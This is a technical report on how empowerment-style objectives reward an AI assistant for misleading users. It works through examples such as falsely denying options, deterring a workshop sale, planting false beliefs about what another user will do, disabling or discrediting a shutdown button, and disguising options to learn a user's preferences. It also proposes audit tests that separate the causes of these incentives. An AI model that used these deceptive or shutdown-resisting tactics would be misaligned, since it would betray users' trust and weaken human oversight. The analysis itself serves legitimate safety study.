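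Heitzig and Potham's robot controls the length of the menu. Suppose instead that twenty options already exist and the assistant can't remove any. With β = 2, the user picks the right one 28% of the time, and the user's score, I, is 0.65 bits. The assistant then falsely says that fourteen are unavailable, and the user believes it. When the user wants one of the remaining six, they now pick it 60% of the time. The other fourteen goals have a capability of zero and add nothing to the sum, so I is 1.09 bits, the same as for a real menu of six and 0.44 bits higher than before the lie.

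If all twenty goals are equally likely, the lie lowers the average user's chance of getting what they want from 28% to 18%. The score rises anyway because ζ is greater than 1, which favours a few reliable goals over many unreliable ones. With ζ = 1, a longer menu would always score higher in this example, so denying options would never raise the score.

The assistant can also raise the score honestly by arranging the menu better. Suppose it sorts the twenty options into four groups of five, and the user picks a group and then an option, allowing for their own possible error at the second step. Ignoring the small delay, I rises to about 1.35 bits, which is higher than with the lie and the unsorted list. But if the assistant also denies two options in each group, I rises to about 1.50 bits. Sorting therefore reduces the gain from lying from 0.44 bits to 0.15 but doesn't remove it.

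### Options the user may want to give up

If the score counts later periods, lying can raise it even when the user makes no errors. People often have good reasons to make choices that use up options, and a false belief can deter them from making those choices.

For example, suppose a workshop owner can do four things with the workshop this year, one of which is to sell it. The behaviour model treats all four as equally likely. If the owner keeps the workshop, they have four options, or 2 bits, in each of the next ten years. If they sell, they have nothing else to do in the model, so they have 0 bits in each of those years. The score in this example is the undiscounted sum of bits.

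If the assistant tells the truth, the expected score is

2 + ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 0 = 17

If it falsely says that planning rules forbid a sale, the owner sees three options this year and keeps the workshop:

log₂ 3 + 20 ≈ 21.6

The lie lowers the score by about 0.4 bits now and raises it by 5 bits later. It would still raise the total if there were only one later year, or if the chance of a sale were as low as 3%. Even if the owner had 1.8 bits a year after selling rather than nothing, compared with 2 without selling, the lie would score slightly higher, at 21.6 bits against 21.5 for the truth.

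The assistant's calculation doesn't include whether this owner wants to sell, so the assistant tells the same lie to an owner who has planned for years to sell and retire as to one who has hardly thought about selling.

Heitzig and Potham's L converts each period's power into a penalty, which is large when power is low, and adds up the penalties rather than the bits. With their parameters ξ, η and ρ all set to 1 and almost no discounting, a period with 2 bits adds ¼ to the total and a period with 0 bits adds 1. In the workshop illustration, L is then about −2.21 after the truth and −1.50 after the lie, so the lie still scores higher. L penalizes the sale more heavily than the plain sum does. Over ten later years, the lie scores higher under the plain sum once the chance of a sale exceeds about 2%, and under L once it exceeds about 1%.

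These differences affect how often a softly maximising assistant lies. If the parameter for the assistant's own choices is 5, its final value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, the assistant is nearly twelve times as likely to make the false statement about the workshop as the true one. For the phone lines, the ratio is less than two if only present power is counted.

Critics of option-based objectives have raised this problem without doing the arithmetic. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that an AI that increases people's empowerment would serve almost any long-term goals they have. Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources but not spend them. Cannell accepted that the objective favours saving, and suggested matching its discount rate to people's own or using learned human values for the short term. Cannell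 also predicts that the AI would use "clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment", but the objective doesn't require those words to be true.

Du and colleagues trained a copilot with too much weight on the player's options, and it kept the lander hovering by overriding the controls. A copilot that could only talk might get a similar result by telling the player that the ground was unsafe.

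### Confirmation requests and self-harm

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to handle irreversible acts more gently than this. They predict that it will sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, because the person may have given the command by mistake and because waiting leaves them able to change their mind. They also predict that it will eventually obey, since otherwise the person could never reach the goal.

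In their worked example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot acts after the person has given the same answer k times in a row, counting the original command. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. The capability for either goal is

C = γₕ^k·(1 − ε)^k / (1 − γₕ^k·[1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k])

The numerator is the discounted chance of k right answers in a row, and the square bracket is the chance of having to start again. With γₕ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once more, and 0.958 if it asks twice more, so it asks once. Heitzig and Potham calculated two requests in 2025, using a formula that didn't discount the final, successful round. As the error rate rises, the best number of requests first increases, then falls because people start to reject their own correct commands.

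This is an honest remedy for the user's errors. With ζ = 2, the single request raises I from 0.67 to 0.89 bits without changing the user's beliefs. The exaggeration about the phone lines raises I by less.

However, the example has little bearing on the workshop, because its robot counts only present power. Such a robot wouldn't lie about the sale either, since the lie lowers present power from 2 bits to 1.58. A robot that also counts later power has a reason to keep the person from acting, and Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025 that it would ask for confirmation more often. They expect it to obey in the end because refusing makes a goal unattainable. In the workshop illustration, losing a goal lowers power by 0.4 bits, and the later years are worth far more than that.

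A self-harm example in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper shows how strongly later power can count. A robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. While awake, the person has the equivalent of 100 goals they can reach for certain, or about 6.6 bits. In a coma, they have only one goal, staying alive. Having the pill adds a goal, but the person might take the pill. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

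They apply this to handing over the pill, but it also applies to speech. If the pill is already in a cupboard and the assistant can't remove it, saying that the cupboard is empty has the same effect on the person's power as taking the pill away. Many people would approve of that lie. But the calculation is the same for the workshop, with less extreme numbers, and the score has no separate term for whether the person has thought the decision through.

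A false belief about switching the assistant off can also raise the score. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot will usually disable a button that destroys it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It will leave a pause button working unless a pause is too likely or would lower the score too much. If the robot couldn't disable the destroy button, it could still raise its score by persuading the person that the button was broken.

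### False statements that the assistant believes

In all these cases, the assistant knows the facts. It can also misinform people because its world model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, a result they call wishful thinking. They are particularly concerned about the human behaviour model. In 2026, they added that errors could also come from how finely the model divides up the world and which goals it includes.

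Suppose the archive is locked and the user knows it, but the assistant's model wrongly represents it as open. The assistant tells the user that the archive is open and calculates that the user's power rises from 0 bits to 1. The user's actual power stays at 0, and a user who wants to be in the archive will walk to a locked door. The assistant gains nothing from the statement being false. If its model had correctly represented the archive as locked, it would have had no reason to say the archive was open.

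Such errors may tend to make the world model too optimistic. The assistant calculates its score from this model, so if training can change the model in ways that raise the score, training will favour a model in which people have many options and rarely err. In the phone illustration, raising the assumed β from 5 to 20 doubles the score for telling the truth, from 0.18 to 0.36 bits, even though the user is the same. An assistant that overrates people in this way has no reason to exaggerate, but it also underestimates how much help they need. In the confirmation example, a robot that assumes no errors obeys at once, which leaves the person's real capability at 0.891 when it could have been 0.964.

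An assistant that underestimates a user's β can lie to the user in the mistaken belief that the lie will increase their power. Suppose a user facing twenty options has β = 3, but the assistant assumes β = 2. The assistant calculates that denying fourteen of the options will raise the user's power from 0.65 to 1.09 bits, so it denies them. The user's actual power falls from 2.40 to 1.94 bits.

An auditor can separate these causes by calculating the score twice, once with the assistant's world model and once with the best available facts. If the statement is true in the assistant's model, the model is wrong. If the statement is false in the model and still scores higher than the truth, the objective rewards the lie, at least for an assistant with that model. The second calculation shows whether the user actually gains any power.

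Comparing predictions with what happens later won't catch every error, because some predictions affect their own outcomes. If the assistant tells a student that they will fail an exam, the student may stop studying and fail. Heitzig and Potham give an abstract version in which the same facts fit several levels of confidence, because someone who expects little from an action seldom takes it and so gets little from it. For predictions like these, Heitzig and Potham suggest asking the model counterfactual questions, such as how the student would have done if the assistant had said nothing.

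## How to check cases with several users

Telling a user whether a door is locked doesn't affect the lock, but telling users about each other can change what they do. What Omar does depends partly on what he expects Ruth to do, so an assistant that talks to both of them can change the behaviour it is describing.

Heitzig and Potham suspect that their own robot, when it has several users, might mislead them about one another. They expect this in coordination games and dilemmas where most Nash equilibria are bad and the outcomes with the most total power are far from any equilibrium, but they haven't analysed the hypothesis formally. The theorems of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't settle the question, since they cover only one robot and one human.

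To check for this incentive, an auditor needs to know what each user expects the others to do and what the assistant predicts the others will do. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model represents these separately. In the model, users' expectations can vary with the state, which can include what the assistant has said. If the designers instead give everyone the same expectations in every state, the assistant has nothing to gain by changing them.

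One worrying pattern reported in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with AI assistants, was assistants making definitive moral judgements about people who weren't in the conversation. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but considerably more often in those about relationships and lifestyle. The study doesn't show that the judgements were false, or that an option-based objective produced them.

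### A belief that makes itself true

Suppose Ruth and Omar have neighbouring allotments and each wants a greenhouse before winter. If both join a shared build, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and both can use the greenhouse. If only one joins, that person gets no greenhouse. Building alone succeeds with probability 0.4. Ruth should therefore join only if she thinks the probability that Omar will join is above 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and the same goes for Omar.

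At first, each thinks the other is 30% likely to join, so both build alone and C is 0.4 for each. Then the assistant tells Ruth that Omar will join, and tells Omar that Ruth will. If they believe it, both join and C rises to 0.9. With ζ = 2 and no other goals, each gains

2 × log₂(0.9 / 0.4) ≈ 2.34 bits

If "no greenhouse yet" also counts as a goal, the gain is about 0.64 bits each.

For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores into the aggregate power

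P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I(s))

where the sum runs over the people. People with little power contribute the most to the sum, so P depends mainly on the worst-off. With ξ = 1 and two equally powerful people, P is simply I − 1, and it also rises by 2.34 bits.

Neither Ruth nor Omar was going to join when the assistant spoke, but both predictions come true because both people believe them. Afterwards, neither has a false belief about what the other does. Neither would do better by switching, so both joining is a Nash equilibrium. Both building alone is also an equilibrium, but a worse one, and the assistant has moved them out of it. The claim "Omar has already signed up" would have stayed false even after he joined, and it would not have earned the assistant a higher score. A user who makes no errors will join if they think the other person is more than 44% likely to join. The assistant might honestly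 raise both users' estimates above 44% by telling them that a shared build usually works and that it is giving the other person the same advice.

The announcement can also backfire. Suppose each person believes it with probability c, independently of the other, and builds alone otherwise. Each then gets a greenhouse with probability

0.9c² + 0.4(1 − c)

This is higher than 0.4 only if c is above 0.44. If few people believe the assistant, it would lower the two users' chances by speaking, because it would sometimes persuade only one of them.

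The assistant may not know whether Omar wants a greenhouse. Heitzig and Potham calculate Ruth's capability by averaging Omar's behaviour over all the goals he might have. If he is equally likely to want a pond, in which case he would stay away, Ruth's chance of success if she joins is only 0.45, barely better than building alone. If Omar has three equally likely goals, her chance is 0.3, and persuading her to join would lower her capability.

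When users make errors, a false prediction may score higher than the true one. Suppose both users are Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. If each knows exactly how likely the other is to join, both join with probability 0.87 and C is about 0.74. If the assistant tells each of them that the other is certain to join, the probability rises to 0.92 and C to 0.80, a gain of about 0.23 bits. Believing the claim makes each user more likely to join, which brings the claim closer to the truth, but it is still false because neither user is certain to join. An assistant could have the same reason to overstate how many people follow a useful social norm.

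### A belief that has to stay false

In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Suppose Ruth and Omar share a water tank for one dry season. Each wants their own vegetables to survive, and each sets their pump once, at the start, without seeing the other's setting. The table gives their chances of success and the aggregate power for ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no other goals.

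| Who rations water | Ruth's chance | Omar's chance | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.64 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | −4.47 |
| Only Ruth | 0.1 | 0.9 | −6.66 |

To get Ruth to ration, the assistant has to convince her, falsely, that Omar will match whatever she does. She then thinks she is choosing between a 0.8 chance if she rations and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't, so she rations. Falsely telling her that Omar will ration doesn't work, because she would then expect a 0.9 chance without rationing and 0.8 with it, and she would open her pump. If the assistant also tells Omar that Ruth will match whatever he does, both ration, and each gains 2 × log₂(0.8 / 0.3), or about 2.83 bits.

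This belief remains false. Omar has already set his pump, so if Ruth opened hers, he would still be rationing and she would get her 0.9. If she understood this, she would open her pump. Correct beliefs would therefore take both of them back to 0.3, the situation Heitzig and Potham describe.

Ruth can go on believing the lie for a while because she expects that she and Omar will both ration, and they do. She finds out only when one of them makes a mistake and the other doesn't match it. Suppose gardeners get a new partner every season and each sets the pump wrongly 5% of the time. Partners' settings then differ in 9.5% of seasons, and a gardener has a 63% chance of seeing this at least once in ten seasons. After that, the assistant has to explain the mismatch away or let the gardener stop believing the lie.

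An auditor can tell the two cases apart by working out what each person would do after hearing the assistant, then checking whether anyone would change their mind if they knew what the others would do and how the others would respond to a change. Nobody does in the greenhouse example with error-free users, but everyone does in the water tank example, so the score there depends on keeping people misinformed.

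### If total power rises, is the lie acceptable?

Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this sort of manipulation is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases aggregate human power as they measure it. For designers who want to discourage it, they suggest a penalty for differences between people's beliefs and the robot's predictions. The water tank example gives their view some support, since both gardeners are far more likely to save their vegetables if the assistant lies to them.

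However, neither gardener agreed to be misled. In the greenhouse case the assistant could ask first, because the plan still works if both people know about it. It can't ask Ruth for permission to make her falsely believe that Omar will match her, because asking would reveal the lie. It could instead propose that both gardeners fit limiters to their pumps. If they accept, they have the same 0.8 chance as with the lie, but without false beliefs. The lie should have to beat this option too, and it fails to because it gives them no better chance.

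Advice is generally hard to distinguish from manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that human goals are underdetermined and open to manipulation, which makes it hard to separate good ways of changing them from bad ones. The problem is less severe for factual beliefs, because they can be checked against the facts. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to check this way, because the assistant helps bring about the outcome it predicts.

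Aggregate power can also rise while some users lose power. Heitzig and Potham proved that with ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0. Gains to two such people can. If a lie takes Ruth from 1 bit to 0 but raises two other gardeners from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each, P goes up. With a larger ξ, it takes a larger group to outweigh Ruth's loss, but for any fixed ξ, a large enough group can do so.

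If Omar discovers the water-tank lie first, he opens his pump while Ruth is still rationing, and P falls to −6.66, well below the −4.47 they would have had without the lie. The long-term score L accounts for this if the assistant's model includes the chance of discovery. With η and ρ set to 1 and no discounting, each season adds a penalty of 2^(−P), which is about 3 when both believe the lie, 22 when neither does, and 101 when only one does. The lie still raises L as long as seasons in which only one believes it make up less than about 19% of the total. An assistant that underestimates how often people find out will therefore lie too much.

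The score may also leave out a kind of power that people lose by relying on the assistant. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. This follows the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that someone is unfree if another person could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Oberman proved that as a person follows advice more often, what they can guarantee never rises, whatever their goal. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, and that the person has a fallback that doesn't depend on the advice.

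Oberman's definition gives a very different result for the greenhouse. Suppose Ruth and Omar each follow the assistant's advice 80% of the time, independently, and otherwise build alone. If the assistant tells both to join, each has a 66% chance of a greenhouse, up from 40%, and individual power rises by about 1.4 bits. But if it told Ruth to join and Omar to stay away, she would have only an 8% chance, so her guaranteed chance has fallen from 40% to 8% even though her score has risen.

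The worst case in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model doesn't capture this loss, because it affects only how people choose, not the power score. They acknowledge that their measures will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Oberman's model also leaves out a possibility. People in it either follow the advice or ignore it, but Ruth might instead treat it as a clue about what Omar has heard and form her own plan.

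So the defence that total power has risen works fairly well for the greenhouse, where the assistant hardly needs to lie. It is much weaker for the water tank, where the benefit lasts only while both people stay misinformed and an honest arrangement would work equally well.

### When the assistant works for only one person

All of this assumes that the score includes everyone affected, but many assistants work for one user and treat other people as part of the surroundings. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies what happens to those other people. It introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds with an assistant, a user the assistant helps and a bystander it doesn't.

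The user and bystander are simulated, and each follows a planned route to a star. Their rewards are independent and both can stand on the star at once, so they don't need to compete. The assistant doesn't know where either of them wants to go. In two of the four main grids, the assistant has a body and moves boxes by pushing them, or by pushing and pulling. In these grids, the user and bystander must each touch a key before going to the star. In the other two, the assistant has no body and can move any box, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

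Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four option-based scores for the user: an estimate of empowerment, the variance measure from Du and colleagues, the number of reachable states, and entropic choice. The user's influence rose and the bystander's fell in all four grids with all four scores. In the first grid, the assistant pushed a box that shut the bystander in a hallway, and never pulled it back. Moving aside would have helped the user just as much. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more and more often during training, though its reward included no term for the bystander.

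Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star around the first grid to make 110 layouts. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block it with the box. These figures don't show how common the problem would be elsewhere, because the researchers designed the grids by hand and the effect depends on a bottleneck that only one person can pass through at a time. The user also started trapped in a corner, which made the contrast as strong as possible.

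The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly compared with an assistant that served the user alone. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), an earlier abstract by the same researchers, described such extensions as a way to empower one person without harming another, but the later results show that they can leave the user with less help.

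These experiments test only physical influence. The assistants can't speak, and nobody in the grids is misinformed. The empowerment estimate also assumes that people move at random, so changing someone's beliefs wouldn't change the score of the current state, though it could change which states come next. If a bystander is in the user's way, falsely telling the bystander that the hallway is closed could keep them out of it, much as freezing them would. Nobody has tested this in Disempower-Grid, but the incentive would be similar.

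The water tank example suggests that such an assistant would mislead people other than its own user. If it works only for Omar, it does best by telling Ruth that Omar will match her and telling Omar the truth. Ruth then rations, Omar doesn't, and his chance rises from 0.3 to 0.9. That is worth 3.17 bits to him, compared with 2.83 if the assistant misleads them both. Ruth's chance falls to 0.1, which doesn't affect the score. This assistant would pass an audit that checks only whether its own user is well informed, so an audit has to cover everyone whose beliefs the assistant can influence.

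Adding Ruth to the score helps only partly. With a plain sum of individual powers, misleading Ruth alone scores −6.95 bits, the same as misleading nobody. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate does better because it counts her loss more heavily than Omar's gain, so misleading her alone scores lower than misleading nobody. But under either formula, misleading both of them scores higher than misleading nobody.

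## How to separate withholding information from stating falsehoods

Option-based scores can reward an assistant for misleading its user, but they may not be the only cause of misleading behaviour. Researchers can test this by studying an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user. If that assistant would also hide or distort facts, something other than a reward for options must be the cause. Emmons and colleagues analysed this case and found three reasons for such an assistant to interfere with what its user sees.

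### When more information can't hurt

Their results look odd at first because of the value-of-information theorem. If someone maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing never lowers their expected utility. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

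One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, when the photos will come out only in fine weather. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of fine weather is 50%, good photos are worth 10 and a wasted trip is worth −6. Going without a forecast is worth 5 − 3 = 2 on average, so the photographer goes. With a reliable forecast, the photographer goes only if the weather will be fine, which is worth 5 on average.

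Good's proof rests on this inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here j is an act, k is a possible observation, and f(j, k) is the expected utility of the act given that observation, multiplied by the observation's probability. On the left, the person picks the best act for each observation, while on the right they must pick one act for all observations. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the person observes.

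The theorem covers one person who makes no errors. When several people have conflicting interests, more information can make them all worse off. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) described a class of games in which more information benefits every player. According to Emmons and colleagues, this class includes games where all players get the same payoff, but only if each player acts once and they all act at the same time. An assistant and its user act over many steps, and each can change what the other sees.

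### Games with a shared goal and partial views

A *partially observable assistance game* has two players, a user and an assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the user knows exactly what earns it. Each player sees part of the state, and each player's actions can change the state and what the other player sees next. An *optimal policy pair* is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together give the highest expected total reward.

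Sharing the user's goal often makes the assistant more open. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. The optimal assistant turns logging on first, so the user can see whether the installation failed, runs the experiment only if it succeeded, and averages 0.5.

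To define hiding, Emmons and colleagues need a way to compare signals. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who sees the first could generate the second from it without knowing the state, possibly using random numbers. For example, a thermometer reading tells you whether it's freezing, but knowing that it's freezing doesn't tell you the reading. This ranking is called the Blackwell order. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a more informative signal as more useful for every decision problem. Many pairs of signals, such as a thermometer reading and a barometer reading, can't be ranked this way.

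An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the user a strictly more informative signal. This is close to withholding information. Doing nothing can count too, for example if the assistant knows that a door is locked and could have shown the user by trying the handle, without changing anything else.

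The Blackwell order ignores whether a signal is true. Suppose an assistant says "open" whenever a door is locked and "locked" whenever it is open. All of its statements are false, but a user who knows this can swap the words and learn as much as they would from an honest assistant. This assistant withholds nothing, and it misinforms only users who don't know about the swap. An auditor therefore needs to compare the signals to detect withholding, and to compare the user's resulting beliefs with the facts to detect misinforming.

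### Hiding options to pass on information

Suppose a user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of its ten versions. Six are available, and two of those work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't say so; it can only remove versions from the list. If it removes the incompatible ones, the user is certain to pick a version that works. If it shows the full list, the user has a one in three chance of picking a working version from the six available.

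Emmons and colleagues proved that the assistant takes observation-interfering actions in every optimal policy pair for this game. The user doesn't need to know what the assistant is doing and can take the list at face value.

This seems to contradict the value-of-information theorem only when we look at each action separately. A user who doesn't know why a version is missing has lost information. But if the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the user can tell from the shorter list which ones work, so the assistant's policy as a whole adds information. Emmons and colleagues proved that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the level of the whole policy. An optimal assistant that does interfere can switch to a more informative policy without losing reward, because the user can ignore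 the extra information and act as before.

Interference is also unnecessary at the level of single actions if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the user unlimited messages with no drawback. In practice, as Emmons and colleagues point out, messages take time to read and the user may misunderstand them.

Emmons and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees only the first rating, and the assistant sees the second rating of some of the products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those with the lowest second ratings and assuming 0.5 for any rating it can't see. The user then chooses among the rest by the first rating, with Boltzmann errors. They ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting.

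When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice for the user. When the user made no errors and the assistant saw no ratings, each extra hidden product lowered the reward. The more ratings the assistant saw, the more products it had to hide to maximize its reward, up to a limit. The table gives exact averages, calculated for this report from the rules of the game.

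| Products hidden | Random user, assistant sees 2 ratings | Error-free user, assistant sees none | Error-free user, assistant sees 2 | Error-free user, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Hiding products is a poor substitute for telling the user about them. If the assistant could tell an error-free user all five of its ratings, the user could add each one to their own rating and would average about 1.48.

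### Disguising options to learn what the user wants

The user can have private information too. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a user picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks a computer for them. The user cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU is from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. If both machines are CPU machines, the user's choice reveals only which brand they like. But the assistant can alter the display so that one looks like a GPU machine, and then the choice reveals the preference that matters more.

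The user's own choice is worth up to 1, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it gets the type right and 0 if it doesn't. If every combination of preferences is equally likely and both machines are CPU machines, an honest display gives 1 + 5 = 6 on average, because the assistant has to guess the type later. The false display gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average. The assistant therefore does better by showing the user something false, even though it shares the user's goal completely.

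The incentive depends on the user choosing based on immediate outcomes. If the user chooses this way in an optimal policy pair for this game, the assistant interferes, even when its policy is judged as a whole. Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't change this, because the missing information is the user's preference.

A user who plays optimally can avoid the problem by using their choice as a code, for example by picking the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since both sides would have to agree on the code and the user would sometimes get the wrong brand. It is simpler to give the user a channel to the assistant, so they can state their preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that with channels in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the user chooses based on immediate outcomes and the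 assistant doesn't interfere. They add that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. This objection is stronger when each decision depends on a different preference, since one question would be enough in this example.

### Leaving out detail to make a choice easier

Even if neither side has private information, the assistant may withhold facts because the user makes errors. Suppose a user must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better flag. After reading the summary, the user expects the better flag to be worth 4.

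For a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1, the summary gives a higher average:

Manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.86

Summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93

The decimals are the user's chances of picking the better flag. The manual makes the user slightly more reliable when the stakes are high and much less reliable when they are low. In the calculation, the user reads both documents correctly and errs more when the difference between the flags is small. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length.

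They proved that for any β above zero, there is a game like this one in which the assistant has to interfere, even when judged by its whole policy. In the flag example, the manual is better if β is below about 0.77. Above that, the summary is better, but its advantage peaks at about 0.09 when β is near 1.3 and falls to about 0.003 by β = 5. They also proved that, in general, information never hurts a user whose β is close enough to zero. For large β, withholding information is better if it only shows how much better the best option is, not which option is best.

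Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, give another example of a Boltzmann-type user who does slightly worse with full information, averaging 3.761 instead of 3.765. But their main result is that when a platform wants users to take a particular action, such as buying a product, its best policy gives less rational users at least as much information as more rational ones. For example, the platform can group products under a quality badge. A badge that only just persuades a fully rational buyer persuades an error-prone one half the time, so the platform does best by making the badge more selective. Whether a user's errors lead to more or less openness therefore depends on what the assistant or platform is trying to achieve.

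Limited attention can also be a reason to withhold information. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) considers an adviser whose only aim is to help someone make good decisions, but that person finds it effortful to pay attention. The adviser may leave out some information so that the person focuses on the most relevant issues.

### Why a user who knows the policy isn't deceived

A person's beliefs are *calibrated* if, for example, the things they consider 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues proved that a user who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the assistant interferes. The user can treat the assistant as part of the environment, like a sensor with a known fault, and apply the rules of probability. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the user also needs to know how it changes.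 A user who is unsure which policy the assistant follows can instead use calibrated probabilities for the possible policies.

In the example with the two computers, suppose half of the pairs contain one GPU machine and one CPU machine, and the rest contain two CPU machines. The assistant makes every pair look like one of each. A user who is certain the display is accurate is wrong half the time, while a user who knows the policy correctly gives it a 50% chance of being accurate. The second user still has a reason to choose by type, because the display may be accurate, so the assistant still learns their preference.

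If the user knows the assistant's policy, interference makes them less certain but leaves their beliefs calibrated, which is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. Few people know the policy of an assistant they use, and for those who don't, the altered display is misinformation.

In the flag example, exaggeration works better than simple withholding only if the user doesn't know the assistant's policy. Suppose the assistant always says that the better flag is worth 7. With β = 1, a user who believes this picks the better flag 99.9% of the time and averages about 4.00, more than with the summary. But a user who knows that the assistant always says 7 learns nothing about the flag's value from the number. They treat the flag as worth 4 on average and get 3.93, the same as with the summary.

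### Finding out which incentives come from rewarding options

To find the source of an incentive to withhold or lie, an auditor can replace the option-based score with how well the user does by their own goals, then recalculate for the same user and possible statements. If withholding or lying still scores higher than telling the truth, an assistant that fully shared the user's goal would have the same incentive, and the cause is usually the user's errors or private information. If telling the truth now scores highest, the cause is the reward for options.

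The table shows the results of this test for the examples from Emmons and colleagues and for the illustrations used for option-based scores. Each result is the user's average reward or their chance of getting what they want.

| What the assistant does | Result with the truth or full information | Result with the lie or withholding | Source of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides incompatible versions | 33% | 100% | Assistant's private information |
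| Disguises a CPU machine | 6 | 10.5 | User's private information |
| Shows only the summary | 3.86 | 3.93 | User's errors |
| Exaggerates the difference between phone lines | 75% | 80% | User's errors |
| Denies fourteen of twenty options | 28% | 18% | Reward for options |
| Says that both printers work | 100% | 50% | Reward for options |
| Tells an owner who wants to sell that they can't | 100% | 0% | Reward for options |

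Changing the objective would help with the last three rows, since an assistant that cared about what these users want would have no reason to mislead them. It would not remove the incentives in the first four rows, where the assistant already serves the user's own goals better by hiding or distorting something. Better communication would help with the first two rows, and reducing the user's errors would help with the next two.

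The denied options belong in the lower group even though the user makes errors there. An assistant that maximised the user's average chance of success across all twenty goals would still tell the truth.

Rewarding options can also go wrong without any false beliefs, as with the useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

One advantage of Heitzig and Potham's robot is that it never tries to learn a person's actual goal, so it has no reason to disguise a machine to find out which type they prefer. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the robot forms beliefs about people's goals and gives likelier goals more weight. This could make the robot more willing to help someone sell a workshop, but it would also give the robot a reason to find out what that person wants, and so possibly a reason to disguise their options.

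The test is harder to apply when users' goals conflict. In the water tank example, both gardeners are more likely to save their vegetables if the assistant misleads them, so an assistant that only wanted to save as many vegetables as possible would tell the same lie. Neither gardener makes errors, and the assistant has no private information about the tank. The incentive comes from the dilemma, which Emmons and colleagues' games can't represent because they have only one user.

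## How to judge whether repeated interaction and trust prevent misinforming

Most of the lies in the earlier examples work only if the user believes them. A user who knows what the assistant's score rewards may not believe it, and a user who catches it lying may stop listening. An auditor has to work out how much these reactions reduce what the assistant can gain by lying. In a single conversation, the user can judge the assistant's honesty only by its incentives, while repeated conversations also give the user a record of its behavior.

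### A single conversation

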